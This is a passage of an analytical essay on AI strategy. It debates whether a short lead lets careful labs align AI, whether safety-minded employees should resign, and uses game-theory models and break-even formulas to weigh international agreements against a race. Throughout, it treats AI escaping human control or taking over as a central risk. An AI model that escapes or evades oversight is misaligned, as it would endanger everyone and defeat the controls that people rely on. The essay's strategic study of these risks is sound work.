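Alexander hopes that developers can rely on a combination of ordinary safety methods for long enough that AI can do the rest of the alignment research. On the EA Forum he asked whether 10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a "subjective century" would solve the problem. To fit a century into six months, each copy would have to work 200 times as fast as a person. The experiments wouldn't speed up as much. If a training run takes a week, only 26 can be done one after another in six months, however quickly the AI thinks in between.

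Mowshowitz reported in November that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks. Later models may do better. But Plan C is at risk if AI becomes good at making AI more capable before it becomes good at making AI safe, because the careless company would then gain more from AI in the same months than the careful ones would.

In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander said that a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander explained that he put the overall risk of catastrophe at 25%. A really good Plan C would be much better than what he expected to happen, so he guessed that it would cut the risk by a little more than half, to about 12%.

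His answer explains where the number came from but doesn't show that six months is long enough. He started from his general optimism and adjusted it, and someone who started from a risk of 80% could follow the same steps and arrive at nearly 40%. The 90% also applies only if the plan goes really well. His overall figure of 25% includes the worlds in which companies stop too late or don't stop at all.

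Part of his optimism comes from thinking that AI models inherit virtue by learning to imitate people. Mowshowitz calls this highly misleading at best. He says it would mean that models start out virtuous and later training corrupts them. He thinks Alexander's version of Plan C could work, but he sees several ways for the risk to exceed 90%. The methods might be inadequate, or the labs might carry them out badly. People might also align AI successfully but use it in a way that still ends in disaster.

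Others doubt that a few months would be enough even if alignment went well. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says the remaining problems include how to treat AI systems that may be conscious, how to stop AI from concentrating power, and how to protect people from AI that is very good at manipulating them. He thinks reducing at least one of these to an acceptable level would probably take a pause of decades. Defenders of Plan C can reply that an aligned superintelligence would help with all of them, but people would have to rely on its advice about consciousness and power before they had worked out how to judge it.

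### Stay or quit?

Supporters of SURA, as Alexander defines it, want every employee who takes alignment seriously to resign. The argument is strongest for people who make models more capable, because their work speeds up the race and the company would have to replace them if they left. It is weaker for safety researchers, because Greenblatt's Plan D consists of little more than a small team inside a company that doesn't much care about safety, and the plan would end if that team resigned.

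Alexander thinks employees of AI companies can achieve something by ordinary means. The companies already have alignment teams and presumably decide their funding in budget meetings, where he imagines employees arguing for a larger share. This is plausible in a company whose leaders are worried, but an employee who wins more money for safety may still be helping the company race faster than before.

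Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that public resignations work. Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic reached far more people than any budget meeting would have, but it is harder to tell what they changed. Amodei published his first call for slower progress four days after Coxon resigned, but he gave other reasons for it and had probably started writing such a long essay before the resignation.

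Grace thinks there is little danger that an alarmed public would demand something foolish, though some people fear it. She complains that her friends treat the public like "a kind of wild and crazy god". If she is right, raising awareness has few downsides, and the main downside of a resignation is losing the work that the employee would have done inside the company.

Both benefits probably shrink as more people choose the same course. The twentieth famous researcher to resign gets far less attention than the first, and the twentieth safety researcher on a team usually adds less than the first. So even someone who accepted all of Alexander's estimates could want a few more resignations, and someone who accepted all of Mowshowitz's could want some people to stay. Similarly, Herd and cousin_it ended up much closer together than they had started when they debated whether to align AI or slow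 it down. They exchanged drafts in private and revised them in response to each other.

Employees can also raise the alarm without leaving, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did at Anthropic. Or they could publicly promise to resign together if their company passed certain warning signs without stopping. This would serve both plans by warning the public now and making the company more likely to stop later. But the employees would first have to agree on the warning signs, which would be as hard for them as it is for their companies.

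## Under which assumptions does an agreement beat a race?

People deciding whether to seek an agreement, or to quit a lab in the hope of winning one, rely on guesses about how likely a race is to end well, how much an agreement would improve the odds, and how likely it would be to hold. Nobody knows these numbers, but simple arithmetic shows which matter most.

### When fear changes the game

This table gives America's results in a prisoner's dilemma, in invented units. China's results are the same with the roles reversed.

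| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America stops | 3 | 0 |
| America races | 5 | 1 |

If China stops, America gets 5 by racing and 3 by stopping. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and nothing by stopping. So both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped.

These numbers don't include the risk that people lose control of AI, which would harm both countries, even if one had stopped racing. Suppose this risk lowers each country's average payoff by 4 units if one country races and by 4.5 if both do, because they would take more risks when racing each other.

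| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America stops | 3 | −4 |
| America races | 1 | −3.5 |

America now does best by copying China. Whether both countries are racing or both have stopped, neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Grace's "safety-or-suicide race" has the same structure. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the expected damage from one country racing exceeds 2 units, which is what America would otherwise gain by racing alone.

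Countries can still race in a stag hunt if they distrust each other. If the chance that China stops is x, America's expected payoff is 3x − 4(1 − x) from stopping and x − 3.5(1 − x) from racing, so America does better by stopping if x is above 20%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Like supporters of racing, they assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But an AI that could defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. In their game, a country gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. With these payoffs, it should cooperate if it is more than 11% confident that the other will. They conclude that an agreement might still work even if inspectors missed a lot.

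Another of their examples is much less encouraging. Suppose America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If America considers both outcomes equally bad, it should build unless an agreement makes it more than 90% confident that China won't. The required confidence is much higher than 11% because America's only gain from cooperation in this example is a lower risk. So knowing that a race is a stag hunt isn't enough to determine how much trust the players need.

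### *Racing to the Precipice*

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

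A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

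s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

If teams know their own capabilities but not their rivals', the risk is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]. If everyone's capability is public, it is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)]. Both formulas apply when μ is small, and Armstrong and colleagues derive others for larger values. With μ = 1, the full set of formulas gives these risks:

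| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and in most cases so do more teams. Disaster becomes less likely when skill matters more. Raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the three risks for two hostile teams from 50%, 67% and 67% to 0%, 33% and 42%. The three researchers were surprised to find that information makes disaster more likely. Teams are safest when they know nothing, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety.

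An agreement could help even the team that expects to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's average result in this model. With two hostile teams, public capabilities and μ = 1, each team gets 1/6 on average. If both took full precautions, the same team would win without risk of disaster, and the average would rise to 1/2. Neither team can reach that average by taking full precautions alone, because its rival would win by taking fewer.

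### What later models change

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, but real companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can race, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety improves at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever.

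A race is the only stable outcome if the risk is low, and pacing is the only one if the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, as in a stag hunt. A company can therefore slow down out of self-interest, without a law.

But the risk may have to be very high before companies prefer an agreement. In the model, two evenly matched companies earn more by pacing together than by racing together if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the profit growth they give up. If profits would grow by 30% a year with racing and 15% with pacing, the companies would prefer to pace only if racing carried a risk of about 15% a year. Most people would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

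In the newer model, secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The 2013 result seems to contradict this because a team in that model can't respond to what it learns by slowing down with its rival. The newer model is closer to the present situation, and Amodei could cite it to argue for embedded evaluators.

Agreements among companies would also leave some dangers in place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to go fast into impatience, disregard for the risk to others, and the contest itself. A deal between labs could end the contest, but the labs might still ignore risks that fall on the public.

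Whether an agreement beats a race also depends on who suffers from an accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the team that ignores safety. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game, in which an unsafe company advances 1.5 steps each round instead of 1 but becomes more likely to suffer a setback of its own. These games model the risk of a failed product better than the risk of extinction, because extinction would harm careful companies too.

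Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply the idea of a shared disaster to countries. Their model, which gave the four outcomes from Safe Harmony to Subversion, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A simplified version shows how bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to be the better choice. In this version, a safe victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe does harm L. If two equal rivals both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. If racing alone guarantees victory barring a catastrophe, it is worth 0.85 − 0.15L, which is less than 0.5 once L exceeds 2.3. For a country that is certain to lose unless it races alone, pausing is worth 0, so it should pause only if L exceeds 5.7.

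In this version, the country that is behind is harder to stop, the opposite of what Goldstein and Salib's footrace implied. The results differ because nobody wins the footrace once it is cancelled, while here the leader still wins, but more slowly. China would therefore have more reason to accept a treaty that froze the contest than one that let America win it at a careful pace.

Roussel and colleagues also find that near-equal rivals are the most likely to race, and that a bigger advantage for the winner leaves less room for a pause. The New Indian Express notes that Trump's claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" puts this advantage at its maximum. Roussel and colleagues' paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

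### A break-even rule

These models explain why countries race but don't say how reliable an agreement must be. Let R be the chance of a good outcome if the race continues, H the chance if an agreement holds, and B the chance if the parties sign one and it breaks. If it holds with probability h, the chance of a good outcome is hH + (1 − h)B. Provided that H is greater than B, this is better than racing when

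h > (R − B)/(H − B).

The top of the fraction is what people lose, compared with racing, if the agreement breaks. The bottom is how much better off they are if it holds than if it breaks. These three cases are illustrations, and nobody has measured their inputs.

| View | R | B | H | How likely the agreement must be to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | About 7% |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 25% |
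| Optimist | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | About 86% |

The pessimist has little to lose, so even an unreliable agreement is a good bet. The optimist would risk 30 percentage points to gain 5, and so would vote against an agreement even if all three thought it had a 50% chance of holding.

The optimist's answer depends heavily on B, the chance of a good outcome if the agreement breaks down. If B were 0.85 instead of 0.60, the optimist would need only a 50% chance that the agreement would hold. The pessimist would never need more than a 12.5% chance, even if a broken agreement always ended in disaster. So people who want to win over optimists should explain what would happen if China cheated, since optimists expect even a successful agreement to improve the odds only slightly.

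According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project tried to design an agreement that would benefit both sides even if each expected the other to cheat as much as it could. Joint control of new chips was part of the design. If the design worked, B would be at least as high as R, and any chance of the agreement holding would be enough to make it better than a race. But a secret project that inspectors missed could still make B much lower.

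R and H depend largely on how long alignment takes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the chance of having learned enough about safety after t years with a standard formula, 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. The formula gives the following chances for six months, about the time Plan C might gain, and for the ten years of the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

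| Average time alignment would take | Solved within six months | Solved within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 95% | Almost certainly |
| 1 year | 39% | Almost certainly |
| 10 years | 5% | 63% |
| 100 years | 0.5% | 10% |

A ten-year agreement adds about 60 percentage points in the two middle rows but less than 10 in the others. A short lead is enough if alignment is easy, and ten years is usually too short if alignment would take a century. The formula treats every month as equally useful, although researchers might learn more in six months with a dangerous model than in several years without one.

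### When is a campaign worth its side effects?

The break-even rule applies to an agreement that governments could sign today. Campaigners first have to make such an agreement more likely, and Alexander worries that some of them are damaging the fallback that would be needed if no agreement is reached.

Let p be the chance of an agreement, A the chance of a good outcome with one, and C the chance without one. A already allows for the possibility that the agreement breaks. A campaign adds d to p and takes c from C. Before the campaign, the chance of a good outcome is pA + (1 − p)C. Afterwards it is (p + d)A + (1 − p − d)(C − c). The campaign is worthwhile if

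c < d(A − C)/(1 − p − d).

Suppose an agreement has a 10% chance and a campaign would raise it to 15%. If the chance of a good outcome is 0.80 with an agreement (A) and 0.40 without one (C), the campaign improves the overall odds as long as it lowers C by less than about 2.4 percentage points. With the same A, someone who put C at 0.10 could accept a drop of up to 4.1 points. If A were 0.90 and C were 0.80, the largest acceptable drop would be only 0.6 points.

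For a single resignation, d is tiny, but so is the harm it could do. With A at 0.80 and C at 0.40, each percentage point added to the chance of an agreement offsets up to about 0.44 points of damage to the fallback. If an agreement already had a 50% chance, each point would offset 0.8 points, because people would be less likely to need the fallback. An employee therefore only has to estimate the ratio between a resignation's effect on the chance of an agreement and its effect on the fallback.

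The other numbers in the formula matter only when a campaign helps one plan and hurts the other. A campaign that hurts both plans, as Alexander thinks calls to stop unilaterally do, is never worthwhile, and one that helps both, as Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions to do, always is.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort. Yet he thinks people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better. This makes sense if they can improve those plans more easily than they can bring about an agreement. A large gap in risk between Plans A and C does not justify a campaign for an agreement if d is close to zero.

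### What the formulas leave out

**Who wins.** Both rules count a good outcome the same regardless of which country achieves it. Suppose instead that the middle case counts only American-led successes as good, that all the successes in a race would be American, and that half of those after a broken agreement would be Chinese. B then falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and the agreement must hold 54% of the time, instead of 25%, to beat a race. Even an American victory might not be good. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could easily stage a coup, and that a hurried, secret project would leave the public no say in preventing one.

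Better AI might have saved some of the people who will die during a halt. If these deaths are counted as being as bad as losing 5 percentage points from H, the optimist should reject any agreement that isn't certain to hold. The pessimist's threshold hardly changes.

**War.** A country losing the race might attack its rival. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a winner would also have to stop the others from continuing, or they would soon have superintelligence too. Both dangers lower R. War could also lower H or B if members of an agreement bombed a country that broke it.

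R can also fall as fear grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. The race would also take time and money from safety research and encourage secrecy. Someone who estimates R from today's fairly cautious companies may therefore be too optimistic about a race run by frightened governments.

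**Estimates that move together.** Someone who isn't sure whether the pessimist or the optimist is right should average their chances of a good outcome, which gives a threshold of about 32%. Averaging their two thresholds would give 46%, which is too high because an agreement helps more if the pessimist is right than it hurts if the optimist is.

An agreement's chance of holding may also depend on how dangerous AI is. Suppose the chance is 30% in either world. The agreement would then be 1 percentage point worse than racing. Now suppose governments are more likely to keep it when AI really is dangerous, so it has a 50% chance of holding in the pessimist's world and 10% in the optimist's. The average is still 30%, but the agreement is now 3 points better than racing. Agreements will tend to hold when people need them most if alarming incidents make governments cooperate, but not if the danger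 stays hidden until it is too late.

An agreement may succeed only partly, for example by lasting three years and then collapsing, or by covering only the largest training runs. In the middle case, suppose there is a 30% chance of partial success, and that partial success gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. The chance of full success then needs to be only 10%, rather than 25%, for pursuing an agreement to beat racing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends considering American regulation first and trying to extend it to other countries later, partly because American regulation would also slow China down. So a country could gain some of the benefit before anyone signs a treaty.

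### From beliefs to strategies

Nobody in this debate has published a full set of inputs, and nobody has stated B. The table therefore uses the worst case, in which a broken agreement always ends in disaster, and the threshold becomes R/H. Christiano and Amodei haven't stated H either, so their thresholds are also based on the assumption that an agreement that held would remove all the risk.

| Who | Stated view | How likely an agreement must be to hold |
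|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone | Any real chance is enough |
| Greenblatt | A 7% risk of takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E | 27%, compared with Plan E |
| Christiano | About a 50% risk of takeover if people build AI as fast and easily as they can | About 50% |
| Amodei | A 10–25% risk of catastrophe | 75–90% |
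| Belrose | Even a successful pause would do more harm than good | No chance is enough |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a takeover is only one kind of catastrophe. Amodei's threshold would be much lower if a broken agreement did little damage. Alexander isn't in the table because his 25% risk can't be used as R, since it covers every possible future, including those with a pause. His other figure, at least a 90% chance of success, applies only to a really good version of Plan C. Vitalik thinks anyone with more than medium confidence about where AI is going is "totally crazy", which is a good reason to treat all these numbers as rough.

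People can still find their place from two beliefs, how long alignment will take and how much damage a broken agreement would do.

| Time alignment needs | A broken agreement is little worse than a race | A broken agreement is much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Decades | Seek an agreement even at poor odds | Seek one anyway, since a race would probably fail |
| A few years | Seek an agreement and prepare a fallback | Start with limits that do little harm if others cheat |
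| A few months | Agree on short, joint delays | Keep the lead and spend it on safety |

The bottom right corner also depends on the assumption that careful developers have a lead of a few months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) accepts that racing ahead and then using the lead to work on alignment might be the best plan if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. If solving alignment takes a year on average, a one-month lead gives about an 8% chance of solving it in time.
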